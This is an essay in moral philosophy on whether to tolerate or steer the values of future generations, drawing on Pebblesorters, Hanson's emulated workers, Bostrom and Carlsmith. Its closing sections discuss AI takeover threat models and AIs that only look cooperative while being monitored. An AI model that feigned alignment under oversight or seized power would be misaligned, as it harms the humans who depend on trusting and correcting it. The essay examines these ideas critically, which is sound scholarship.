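# Tolerating or Steering the Values of Our Descendants

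## The dispute and the terms it uses

Every generation leaves the world to successors who share only some of its values. Writers on moral philosophy and the long-term future disagree about how people alive today should respond. Some would leave later generations to work out for themselves what is worth caring about, while others would try to influence the answer because they think a future can go badly even if everyone living in it is satisfied. Besides biological people, several of these writers consider minds that run as software, whose values might change much faster than human values ever have.

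Suppose that, a thousand years from now, the Earth belongs to a people whose passion is sorting pebbles into heaps. They consider some heaps correct and others incorrect but cannot explain why, and they eat, mate and work only so that they can build more correct ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, invented these Pebblesorters in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008). His fight wars over disputed heaps, but the ones imagined here obey their laws, treat one another well and would not trade their lives for anyone else's. John Rawls described a one-man version of the case, someone whose wish is to count blades of grass, which Donald Bruckner's *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* calls the classic example. Rawls's case raises the question of whether getting what he wants makes the man's life go well, and a whole population of such people raises the further question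 of whether something has gone wrong when nobody is left who wants anything else.

Someone who would let the Pebblesorters come can argue that they harm nobody and like their lives, so the wish to have music lovers in their place is a wish to extend one culture's tastes over people who get no say. Earlier generations were just as sure of themselves. The forum essay *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* imagines nineteenth-century people with the power to shape later centuries, who might have fixed their gender roles and colonial hierarchies in place, and finds no reason to think present people are wiser. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases a debate in which the economist Robin Hanson appeals to fairness. Hanson asks why descendants should not choose what they become, as people now choose for themselves. These arguments often come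 with a charge of parochialism, the claim that preferring our own values in the future is only bias toward our own group or time.

The opposing argument starts from what it means to care about something. Someone who thinks friendship and music matter has a reason to want the world to contain them, even long after their own death. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, gives Hanson roughly this answer in the same debate, saying that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if values left to themselves would change until the world held nothing worthwhile by our present values, then anyone who wants the future to have value needs to exert more control over it. On this view, a person who is indifferent to the Pebblesorters has given up on everything the Pebblesorters lack. Carlsmith accepts the logic but admits he is uneasy about controlling what future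 people value.

### Values, drift and steering

A person's values are the things that person cares about for their own sake and treats as reasons to act. This definition is hard to apply. Grace would not mind losing her taste for broccoli if she still had food she enjoyed, because her underlying value would remain. Hanson replies that people are poor judges of which of their aims are underlying. They do not know, for example, whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse. Hanson also thinks no principle determines how abstractly to describe a value. A listener may accept losing one song if hip hop survives, losing hip hop if music survives, and losing music if people still have something complex and difficult that rewards skill. By that last standard, the Pebblesorters have kept what mattered about music, since large heaps are hard to get right and some of their heaps are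 works of art. Anyone who finds their world empty is describing values less abstractly, and needs to explain why that level of description is the right one.

Value drift is change in what a population or lineage cares about that its earlier members did not choose and might not endorse. Drift can turn out well. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes a related idea, an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and he allows that such a future may still be worth having. Values can also drift without any new ones appearing, if people's priorities change. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, counts this as *value change*, along with change in the values themselves. A society that began with pebble heaps as a pastime could become the Pebblesorters by reordering what it already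 liked. Hanson expects a great deal of drift even without AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that human cultures are very plastic and have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change. He expects those rates to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

Steering is deliberate action by people today to influence the values that later beings will hold. Examples include setting a school curriculum and deciding which kinds of mind to build. At its extreme, steering could produce lock-in, a state in which a set of values is so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists developments that could have effects this durable, including institutions enforced by advanced AI, the first immortal beings and the power to modify oneself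 in lasting ways.

Few people who favour steering want to go that far. Carlsmith would leave room for moral progress that people would endorse on reflection, that is, after careful thought and with fuller information. The essay on intergenerational meddling recommends something looser still. It says present people should act like gardeners, who tend the soil and pull the weeds without knowing what will bloom, rather than like architects, who try to fix the structure. But somebody has to decide which plants are weeds. People who protect open debate and root out despotism are already steering their descendants' values, though more lightly.

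The word "descendants" means whoever inherits our civilization, which plainly includes our great-grandchildren. Most of the writers in this dispute also discuss emulations, or ems. An em is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would and can itself be copied. Writers disagree about whether artificial minds with no human original also count as descendants. Hanson thinks they do, and in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) he attributes others' reluctance to include them partly to prejudice and partly to fear of change.

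### Four ways for values to change

Values can change through reflection, selection among people, social pressure, or direct alteration of minds. Most real cases involve more than one of these, but they work differently enough to treat separately.

Reflection changes people's minds by showing them something about what they already care about. In Yudkowsky's parable, the Pebblesorters approve only of heaps with a prime number of pebbles, though none of them has worked this out. Two of their countries go to war over heaps of 1,957 pebbles, and the war ends when a philosopher sets a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. Multiplying 103 by 19 gives 1,957, so 1,957 is not prime, and the demonstration persuades even the country that had been building the heaps.

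Selection changes a population without changing anybody's mind, because people with some values or habits leave more successors than others. Assadi's historical example is the spread of agriculture. Farming fed more people per acre than foraging did, so farmers tended to win fights over land, and hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen this outcome, given the choice. The example concerns a way of life more than values, but Assadi thinks competition can also act on values directly. That would be a problem for any plan to wait and choose later, because competition would have already changed what people want by the time they could choose.

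Social pressure works on people who want to fit in, or who find that the world rewards one attitude and punishes another. Hanson thinks it changes attitudes far more than argument does. As Lantz reports the claim, people mostly go along with their world as it changes, and argument is seldom the important force. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who debated Hanson, objected that this was not true of him. He may well be right about himself, but he is unusually argumentative, and one person's case is weak evidence about populations.

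Direct alteration acts on the mind itself, through a drug, surgery or an edit to software. It also includes designing new beings who have the desired values from the start.

Whether anyone should accept a change of values may depend on how it happened. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* defends the view that some changes of value are legitimate and others illegitimate. Suppose two people care nothing for pebbles. One, whose friend sorts them into heaps, suspects she is missing something and spends a year among the heaps, free to leave whenever she likes, until she sees the appeal. A sect drugs the other and keeps him from his family until he feels the same. Both now love heaps, but most people would object only to what happened to him. Judging the process also avoids a problem with judging the result. After a change of values, the old self may condemn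 what the new self approves, but both selves might agree that nobody should acquire values by being drugged.

How people come to hold a value can also be evidence about its merit. If humanity came to love pebble heaps after centuries of free and well-informed argument, a sceptic would have some reason to wonder what the heap-lovers had noticed. The sceptic would have much less reason to wonder if heap-lovers had merely outbred everyone else.

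But a test of how freely a person changed applies only to someone who exists both before and after the change. Selection can transform a population without changing any individual's mind, and a designed being has no earlier self whose wishes could have been overridden. Nobody in either case was changed against their will, so anyone who still objects needs a different reason.

### Tolerating a future and judging it

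In everyday speech "tolerance" often means not minding. Rainer Forst, the political philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, defines it more precisely, with three components. The objection component is the tolerant person's judgment that a belief or practice is wrong or bad. Without that judgment, the attitude is indifference or approval. The acceptance component supplies reasons for putting up with the belief or practice anyway, such as civil peace or respect for other people's convictions. The rejection component marks the point where the reasons against it become strong enough that toleration should stop. In *Between Domination and Justice*, Forst writes that the reasons for acceptance outweigh the objection without removing it.

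A present-day critic therefore tolerates the Pebblesorters if she thinks a life spent building heaps is a waste, still thinks people should run their own lives, and would stop tolerating them if they began to kill those who built heaps of the wrong size. Toleration must also be voluntary, so a person who puts up with a practice only because she cannot stop it is enduring it rather than tolerating it. Forst allows that powerless people can be tolerant, provided they would not suppress the practice even if they had the power. This allowance is useful when discussing the distant future, because nobody knows how much present people can do about it.

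One of Forst's puzzles bears on the charge of parochialism. It concerns a racist who restrains himself from acting on his views. Calling him tolerant would make his prejudice part of a virtue, and the stronger his hatred, the more tolerant he would be. Forst concludes that the objection in toleration must be at least minimally reasonable, and that the racist should give up his beliefs rather than just restrain himself. If distaste for the Pebblesorters is prejudice of that kind, toleration is the wrong thing to ask for. People often confuse two arguments for leaving descendants alone, one holding that nothing is wrong with the alien future and the other conceding that something is wrong but denying that present people may interfere.

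On Forst's account, the concept of toleration does not supply its own reasons, so the second argument must find them elsewhere. Between contemporaries, they often come from reciprocity. Groups of roughly equal strength leave each other in peace, or citizens respect one another as equals under rules all can accept. The unborn have no power over the living, so the relation looks more like what Forst calls the permission conception, in which an authority lets a minority live as it wishes on the authority's own terms. The French crown did this with the Edict of Nantes in 1598. Goethe thought that tolerating people in this way insulted them. A better reason for toleration would be respect for future people that does not depend on what they can do in return.

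Tolerating a future doesn't remove the objection to it, so a person can tolerate a future and still regret it. "Is this future worse?" and "may we prevent it?" are separate questions. Philosophers call the first kind evaluative and the second deontic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* discusses how the two are related. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith explains why a future can be worse without our being permitted to prevent it. A theory of what makes a world good applies to the entire world, including what people do at home, whereas liberal ethics divides the world into spheres and leaves each person mostly free inside his own. A man who spends his evenings drunk in front of bad television might get more pleasure from Mozart, but his neighbours still may not break in and change the channel.

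The comparison works less well when the neighbour has not been born. Carlsmith grants that it is hard to say when something becomes someone's, and the future is a hard case. Choices about the future also raise the non-identity problem: they often change who will exist, so people born later cannot say that the choices made them worse off. Carlsmith pictures a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who cares only about something worthless. Somebody diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duty. This does not brainwash Sally, because she never exists. The example shows that steering does not always violate the minds of those it affects. It leaves open whether anyone has the standing to push the boulder, and it does not cover children already born, whose values adults shape every day.

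### Who judges, and by what

Anyone who calls the Pebblesorters' world better or worse is judging it from a standpoint, meaning a set of values. The standpoint can be that of present people, most of whom will find that world impoverished, or that of future beings such as the Pebblesorters, who will find it splendid. Carlsmith observes that nearly anyone who comes into existence with certain values is glad that nobody arranged for different ones. The standpoint can also be that of an idealized observer, a hypothetical person who is better informed and reasons better than any actual person. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which looks to what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, is an attempt to describe what such an observer would conclude. That conclusion will depend on whose values the observer starts from, unless observers who start from different values would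 end up agreeing.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. In *The Rational Foundations of Ethics*, Sprigge (1987) suggests that a judgment is objectively true if accepting it is a way of registering something that exists independently, though he warns that this short account skips over a great many difficulties. For a realist, the Pebblesorters may be mistaken about what matters, and so may people today. Anti-realists deny that such independent moral truths exist. They can still care about music and act to protect it, but they will not claim that it matters regardless of anyone's attitudes.

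Whether someone believes that some values are correct or that none are doesn't settle whether they should steer the values of their descendants. In the parable of the Pebblesorters, a minority called Heap Relativists think no heap is more correct than any other, and they warn against building intelligent machines because the machines might favour heaps that Pebblesorter civilization rejects. Most Pebblesorters believe that any sufficiently clever mind would see at a glance which heaps are correct, and they press on with the machines.

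## Emulated workers selected for their love of work

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a population whose values might dismay people today, and explains how it could descend from ordinary human beings without anyone planning it. Yudkowsky did not have to explain how a people could come to care only about pebbles. Hanson supposes that ems become cheap to make within a century or so, before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. That order looks much less likely now than it did in 2016, but his argument about values requires only that minds can be copied cheaply.

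A copied em is already trained, so an employer who needs a thousand programmers can fill the jobs with copies of one gifted and tireless programmer. Hanson estimates that once ems of about a thousand people compete for work, almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. Most of the wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original person. Ems work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. "Spurs", copies that begin at the start of a workday and retire or end by its close, do much of the work. Hanson expects ems to regard such an ending as something they won't remember rather than as death. The whole era lasts a year or two by the calendar, but a typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, so ems experience it as a millennium or more.

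Ems are poor, but they need not go hungry or fall ill, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds. Hanson writes that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em." Biological humans can no longer earn wages, but they grow rich from their investments and live at the margins of em society.

### How a minority becomes the population

Hanson had worked out the mechanism two decades earlier, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagines a contract lawyer who already runs as software. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, even if it starts out in debt for its own brain. She keeps agreeing as long as wages stay above her minimum. Other lawyers may refuse to be copied on any terms, but that doesn't keep wages up, because her copies take the jobs. Wages fall to about the lowest that any willing lawyer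 will accept, and copies of that lawyer become a large share of all contract lawyers.

Hanson concluded that copying could make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. Among biological people, such evolution takes generations, and lately the world has changed too fast for it to keep up. A copy needs no childhood or schooling, so the only limits on how fast a type can spread are economic and political.

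An invented example shows how small an advantage is enough to change the workforce. Suppose that one em worker in 100 accepts no leisure, while the other 99 insist on four hours a day. Employers get slightly more from her, so the ratio of her copies to everyone else's grows 10% each period. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so after *n* periods it is 1.1ⁿ/99. Her copies become the majority once 1.1ⁿ exceeds 99, which happens when *n* is greater than ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48.2. They make up about a tenth of the population after 25 periods, more than half after 49, and 99% after 97. By the 49th period, average leisure has fallen from almost four hours a day to less than two, although no worker has given up any free time or changed her mind. If a period were a week, her copies would become the majority in less than a year.

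The rarity of such people only delays the result. Only a minority of Americans are workaholics, according to *A Post-Pandemic Update and the Future of Work*, a chapter in a book from Cornell University Press. But if workers who want no leisure started as one in a million instead of one in 100, they would still become the majority after about 145 periods, roughly three times as long. It would be a better protection if their advantage disappeared, for instance because people who never rest do worse work.

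### Approving of the future in advance

Hanson expects many readers to dislike the em world. He compares them to parents considering disowning children whose values they oppose, and he asks them to try hard to see that world as its residents would before rejecting it.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made that attempt in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). He agrees with Hanson that our ancestors would view our era with horror. But he is infuriated when people conclude from this that, because their ancestors were wrong to object to racial equality or secularism, they can approve now of whatever values the future brings. He recalls a science fiction story set in a conventional future of starships and alien confederations, except that rape was legal and people considered it bigoted to object. Readers were furious with the author for imagining this. Alexander suspects that people who say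 they accept any future values are picturing values slightly more progressive than their own. In Forst's terms, their attitude has no objection component, so it is approval rather than toleration. Alexander credits Hanson with describing a future that tests this attitude.

Alexander's fears go beyond long hours. Hanson allows for a limited set of "tweaks" to em minds, and Alexander thinks employers would quickly use them to suppress sexual desire and keep workers on permanent stimulants. Worse, an employer might control a worker's reward centre, the part of the brain that produces pleasure. Employers could effectively combine tweaks, which alter existing minds, with copying, which determines which minds exist. In most societies, widespread moral disgust makes a practice harder to carry on, but employers of ems could get around it by copying the 1% of people who don't mind a practice that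 the other 99% find monstrous.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that most of the people we respect and celebrate today are workaholics. Alexander has a demanding job and also writes long, careful essays, and Hanson thinks there would be demand in an em economy for many copies of him pretty much as he is. Hanson also thinks Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks produce more, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. People whose minds wander can notice hidden problems or opportunities, and love and sex help people form relationships that matter at work.

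This is a good reply to the prediction that ems would soon be little more than machines. In the example above, it implies that the worker who accepts no leisure has no advantage. But it gives us reason to expect breaks and daydreams to survive only as long as they make ems more productive. A commenter under Hanson's post pointed out that an em who did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over an industry, so researchers would have a strong incentive to look for one. Hanson says he isn't offering long-term assurances, and that it is reasonable to worry about what will be lost.

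### Whether anyone could stop it

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if the things we value no longer gave a competitive advantage. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that a long record of progress gives us good reason to expect evolution to keep improving things. In one of his scenarios, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules, until their society is rich and technically brilliant but nobody in it is conscious. In another, which he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but spend their lives on repetitive drudgery that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure." Love, jokes, games and art disappear because those who spend time on them fall behind. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological people as such, since he sees no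 fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

He considers whether play might survive as a form of display, as the peacock's tail did. An em with time to spare for poetry would be advertising its abilities. But much display in nature serves mating, and copies don't need to mate. An auditor able to inspect a mind directly could also certify its abilities more efficiently than by judging its poems. And some displays are not worth having, such as the potlatch ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

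If Bostrom is right about the pressure, individuals cannot resist it by their own choices. He calls beings who keep both consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic", and those who give up either will outgrow them, just as happened to the leisured workers in the example. Preventing new kinds of worker from arising would not help either, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. He would instead change the economic incentives, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidizing eudaemonic minds. A country that did this alone would become less productive than its rivals, which would eventually displace it. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It might be a dictatorship, a democratic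 world government or a stable alliance of leading powers. Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but says it would require strong surveillance and be hard to manage.

Bostrom does not claim to know that we are heading for either scenario. He argues that if competition does lead there, doing nothing leaves the outcome to whoever reproduces fastest. He also argues that fitter beings would not deserve to inherit the world just because they are fitter, since a plague that killed every mammal would have been fitter than the mammals, and that would not be a good outcome.

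Bostrom's remedy is dangerous because a power able to stop selection everywhere could also lock in its own values. He answers that such a power, which he calls a singleton, could permit experiments and intervene only when one turned out badly, but someone would still have to decide which outcomes were bad. The stakes also depend on what one wants to protect. Eudaemonic beings might survive indefinitely, in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrank towards nothing. Bostrom calls this a disaster too, because others would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. Someone who only wanted people like us to continue existing might accept this outcome, which is roughly the situation of Hanson's wealthy human retirees.

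### What the ems' contentment shows

In Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asked Hanson to rate three scenarios from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the Age of Em, and the Age of Em if it ended in human extinction within one objective year. Hanson objected that his book dealt in facts and that his values should not matter to its quality, but he answered. He gave the first scenario a 2, taking it to mean that humanity carried on without ems or any other AI until it died out naturally. He gave a 5 to reaching the em stage with a decent chance of continuing further, and a 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later.

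Caplan was appalled, and wrote in a second Econlib post (2016) that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that even an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson replied in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. This is a fair point, but by Hanson's own scores the gain from reaching the em era is thirty times the loss from extinction.

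Caplan and Hanson disagree partly about consciousness. Elsewhere on Econlib (2016), Caplan says that Hanson's lack of interest in biological humans makes sense if ems are literally conscious but not otherwise. If they are conscious, the value of their world depends heavily on how to count them. Hanson thinks the em world does well by the utilitarian measure of how many creatures find their lives worth living, but most of his trillions of ems would be copies of about a thousand people. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether living the same life *N* times is worth roughly *N* times as much as living it once, or about the same. Most ems are not exact repetitions, because they begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences. A thousand spurs who each exist for an hour are much closer to exact repetitions. If repetition adds little value, Hanson's 5 is too high.

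The score also depends on the ems being right that their lives are good. Caplan doubts that they would even be content. He expects employers to prefer docile, "robot-like" workers and to drive them with threats, as Stalin drove his nuclear scientists. Hanson answers that the best comparison is with the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not motivated by threats of pain. Caplan replies that those people are free to quit. If Caplan is right, the ems themselves would condemn their world, which leaves little to dispute. Hanson's version is harder to judge because its ems are glad to be alive and would say so.

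Philosophers have long distrusted contentment among people with few options. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Jon Elster used the story to illustrate a kind of adaptation in which people unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have, to escape the discomfort of wanting it. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* describes women who had known no other way of living and did not think of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme raised their awareness, they protested to the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

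The women stopped being satisfied once they learned what else was possible, but one of Hanson's em workers probably wouldn't. She is a copy of someone who lived among people with free evenings and chose to work through her own. Given a month on a virtual beach, she might well ask to go back to work after a week. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* summarizes Elster's complaint as being that adaptive preferences are not autonomous. This complaint does not apply to the em worker, because nothing made her give up an earlier wish for leisure. It applies much better to a worker whose employer controls her reward centre, since that worker would approve of anything.

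The sour-grapes diagnosis may fit some of Hanson's readers better than it fits his ems. On Econlib, Caplan accuses Hanson of "sweet grapes", or trying to persuade people that they will like a frightening future once they have it. A reader who decides that the em era is inevitable, and then finds that it doesn't sound so bad, has adjusted their preferences to what seems possible, much as the fox did when it decided that the grapes it couldn't reach were sour.

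Selecting ems for their love of work limits what we can learn from their contentment. Most accountants can stand accounting, because those who couldn't have left. Their contentment is decent evidence that the work suits them, but poor evidence that it would suit everybody. Similarly, a happy em gives us some reason to think that her own life goes well for her, but almost none to think that a life of work is better than one with more leisure, since few copies remain of people who thought otherwise.

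Even the evidence about her own life is weaker than it looks. Competition in Hanson's scenario favours the people who will accept a copy's life on the lowest terms, who may not be those who enjoy it most. Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, takes seriously the possibility that people are unreliable judges of how well their lives are going, and argues that this should worry anyone who creates new people. Selecting workers by the terms they accept would make this problem worse. Suppose a thousand lawyers have equally good lives, but some overrate their lives and others underrate them. The one who agrees to be copied at the lowest wage will probably be among those who overrate their lives most, and her copies will make the same mistake.

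Outsiders still cannot ignore what the ems say. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, cites growing evidence that disabled people report welfare no worse than other people's, and sometimes better, which is a problem for anyone who assumes that their contentment must be a delusion. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences shaped by limited options are fully rational and worth pursuing. The most important argument for the ems is Khader's (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, that a lack of autonomy does not reliably identify the preferences that trouble us, and that identifying them takes a theory of the good. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her later book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, describes it as locating the fault in preferences that fail to lead to flourishing lives.

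A critic of the em world therefore has to say what a flourishing life contains and which parts of it the ems lack. This is hard because Hanson's ems have friends and lovers, tend to be married and religious, and differ from many admired people today mainly in degree. The critic can say that the ems have too little idleness or are too alike, but the ems may not see these as losses.

### Defending values one admits are arbitrary

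Alexander concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people selected to be happy working eighteen hours a day. He then asks whether he could accept that his values are "provincial and arbitrary" and still defend them because they are his.

This answers the charge of parochialism better than a claim to superior wisdom would, though it may sound like giving up the argument. A mother knows that she would have loved a different child if one had been born instead, but she doesn't conclude that her love for her son is a bias to be corrected. Similarly, a value's accidental origin doesn't by itself show that a person has no reason to act on it. A critic who moves from "your values are an accident of your time" to "you have no business preferring them" must also assume that only values with some impartial backing can give anyone reasons. Many moral realists would say that the best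 values do have such backing, and an anti-realist can reject the demand for it.

But anyone can use this defence. The traditionalist ancestors Alexander mentions could have used it against racial equality, and the ems could use it against anyone who wanted to shorten their hours. It explains why a person may go on caring about leisure after the world has stopped, but it gives an em no reason to start. It also doesn't settle what a person may do to protect those values. Alexander speaks of any sacrifice of blood or tears, which would be hard to justify against billions of contented workers who had harmed nobody. A limit on copying, adopted before the first em existed, would be easier to defend. It would frustrate people who wanted to be copied, but it would not kill any ems, and its supporters could say openly that they wanted the future to include people who make time for leisure.

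## Robin Hanson's claim that AI systems are our descendants

Ems at least start out as copies of particular people. Hanson also counts as heirs artificial minds that copy nobody, and his case for them begins with a claim about ordinary human beings. In the spring of 2023 thousands of people signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research. Many people at the time feared "unaligned" AIs, meaning AIs that would not do what we would have wanted. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that our future was never going to be aligned, with or without AI. With its unstated steps filled in, his argument runs as follows:

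1. Human beings are culturally very plastic, so people raised differently can come to value very different things.
2. Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
3. Those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.
4. So even without AI, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours. They will be unaligned too.
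5. AIs will not be much more alien, or much more dangerous, than those human descendants.
6. So people who dread unaligned AIs but hardly worry about unaligned humans are showing partiality toward their own kind.

The third premise is less extravagant than it sounds, because the economy has already made a jump of that size. In the debates that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson says that the economy now doubles about every 15 years, whereas a few hundred years ago doubling took 1,000 years. That is a speed-up of about 67 times. Another fiftyfold speed-up would cut the doubling time to less than four months. If culture kept pace, a decade would bring as much change as five centuries at today's rate, and people alive now might have to share the world with descendants stranger and more powerful than themselves.

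Only minds that run as software seem able to speed up the economy that much. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who debated Hanson, could not easily imagine technology advancing without moving toward AI. If only AI can speed up the economy enough, the third premise fails in a world without AI, and human values there might drift no faster than they do now. Hanson can answer that ems would speed it up instead, or that slow drift would lead to the same values later. He sees little reason to care about how many years pass, rather than how much happens to the creatures living through them.

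He then compares this human future with the one his readers feared most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself ("fooms"), takes over and kills everybody. He lists three differences. The AI comes from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, which he doubts can matter so much. The change happens much faster, which he finds implausible. And a lone AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. A reader commented that "all humans die" seemed an important difference too. In a note to the post, Hanson had asked how sure people were that human descendants who changed that fast would spare earlier generations.

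### Descendants and rivals

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette in August 2023, Hanson added an argument about kinship. He says evolution has made creatures wary of strangers who compete with them and indulgent toward their own descendants, even very different ones. He thinks the instinct to fight future AIs is misfiring, because people who compare them to an alien invasion are treating them as strangers even though we are the ones making them. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and he says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. In his view, we are now giving AIs our tendencies toward laughter, friendship, art, law and democracy, and he expects them to pass these on when they build better AIs.

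Hanson compares AIs to people who leave Earth to live in space. He thinks it would plainly be a mistake to keep everybody on Earth for fear that people in space, having more room, would eventually dominate those who stayed and might even kill them. No space people exist yet, and those who leave will carry our lineage with them. In his view, AIs would likewise carry it into a wider range of possible minds. In his debates he called a faction "fertile" if promoting it spreads your genes or your ideas, as promoting your family does. Your own generation is an infertile faction, because favouring it over later ones spreads neither. He also counts biological minds, as opposed to artificial ones, as an infertile faction.

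In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that AIs are literally our descendants, in reply to readers who objected that AIs have no DNA and so are descendants only by metaphor. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, a thing has descendants if it causes similar later things that share its tendency to do so. He accepts that this definition has some odd results. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, they are technically your descendants, though poor ones, because they have little in common with you and soon stop. A computer virus you write, your novel and the writers who imitate it are also your descendants. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from you, most need your support, do the least harm to your other descendants and seem likely to spread in a wide range of circumstances. He expects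 advanced AIs to do well by these standards.

This definition is so broad that calling something your descendant gives almost no guidance on how to treat it, so the guidance has to come from Hanson's four criteria. AIs that pushed human children aside would fail the criterion about harming other descendants. A reader also commented that our instincts and traditions make us care about human offspring, and that applying the word "descendant" to AIs does not make us care about them too. Hanson is right that DNA is not essential, since adoptive parents know the child is theirs. But they love someone they are raising, and would still love her if she took up none of their habits or opinions.

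Hanson's appeal to evolution is weaker still. Natural selection favours whatever gets copied, and indulgence toward offspring has spread because offspring carry copies of their parents' genes. A biological instinct to favour AIs over one's own children would soon die out. Hanson avoids this problem by counting cultural inheritance as well as genes, but cultural selection favours whichever traits spread, including those of chain letters. In any case, what selection favours need not be what anyone should value. Hanson calls fighting one's descendants over their strangeness "a huge evolutionary mistake", but a man who spends his weekends hiking instead of donating sperm also makes an evolutionary mistake, and he has not misunderstood his own interests.

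The fact that AIs are not yet our rivals also does little to help Hanson's case. Anyone deciding whether to create something has to ask what it will do once it exists, and Hanson's April post predicted conflict between living people and their strange descendants. He also allows, in a parenthesis, that some hostility to space might make sense for people who expect their personal descendants to be less suited to it than others. Almost everyone alive is in the same position with AI, because their grandchildren will be biological.

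Hanson has a standard for what our descendants should be like, though a much less demanding one than Mowshowitz's. Mowshowitz asked how bad the AIs would have to be before Hanson wished we had never built them. Hanson said he would regret building them if he would rather humanity had lived some number of years longer and then gone extinct. He found such judgments very hard to make, but said that vast uniformity going on to the horizon would be pretty disappointing. Descent alone can't explain that disappointment, since a uniform civilization could be descended from us just as surely as a varied one.

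### Whether AIs would be stranger than people

The argument depends mostly on premise 5. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Carlsmith examines Hanson's complaint that people "other" AIs, or single them out for suspicion because they are different. On Carlsmith's reconstruction, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder, overthrow governments and take property, and because they think AI values are more likely to lead to a future with almost nothing of value in it. Hanson has to show that both beliefs are false before he can attribute the extra fear to partiality. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky and others who share his fears are generally willing to care about digital minds and do not object to their being made of silicon. Some differences also justify fear, as when people try to restrain a neighbour who likes to murder and has gained power,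 which does not make them bigots.

Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because they will do our jobs. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, his earlier Quillette essay, he says companies will shape AIs to think and act roughly like people so that they fit into roles people now fill. He also expects companies to test and monitor them, because most mistakes will hurt the companies and their customers. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from training AIs to fit the human economy to AIs with values like ours. An AI could behave as its job requires without sharing our values, just as an undercover detective can be a model gang member for years. Hanson replies that people can deceive too, which is why employers test for it.

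Hanson also compares training to school, where adults pressure children to act as if they shared adult values, and most children eventually come to share them. This is a fair description of much upbringing, but children have brains like their teachers', so it doesn't show what the same pressure would do to a very different kind of learner. An AI that had only learned to look cooperative would fill its role just as well, at least while people were checking its behavior.

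Hanson suggests that AIs could be kept from taking everything by the same things that restrain people now. Most working adults could try to kill the retired and take their savings, and he thinks the threat of punishment and disapproval does more than altruism to prevent this sort of thing. Revolutionaries also have to fear that a first revolution would make a second one, against them, easier. He warns that people could create the enemy they fear by enslaving AIs that resent it. He thinks freeing them would cost little, because copying would keep AI wages close to subsistence anyway.

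Carlsmith doubts that these incentives would protect humans once AIs held most of the hard power, meaning the ability to use force. Workers have their own reasons to protect the pensions of the retired, because they expect to be old one day and their parents already are. AIs would have no such reasons to protect humans, because they will never become human. A law against robbing humans would then depend on AIs continuing to find it useful, perhaps because they feared that robbing humans would set a precedent for robbing AIs. That fear might be enough, but the line between AIs and humans is clear, and AIs might be confident that the robbery would stop at humans.

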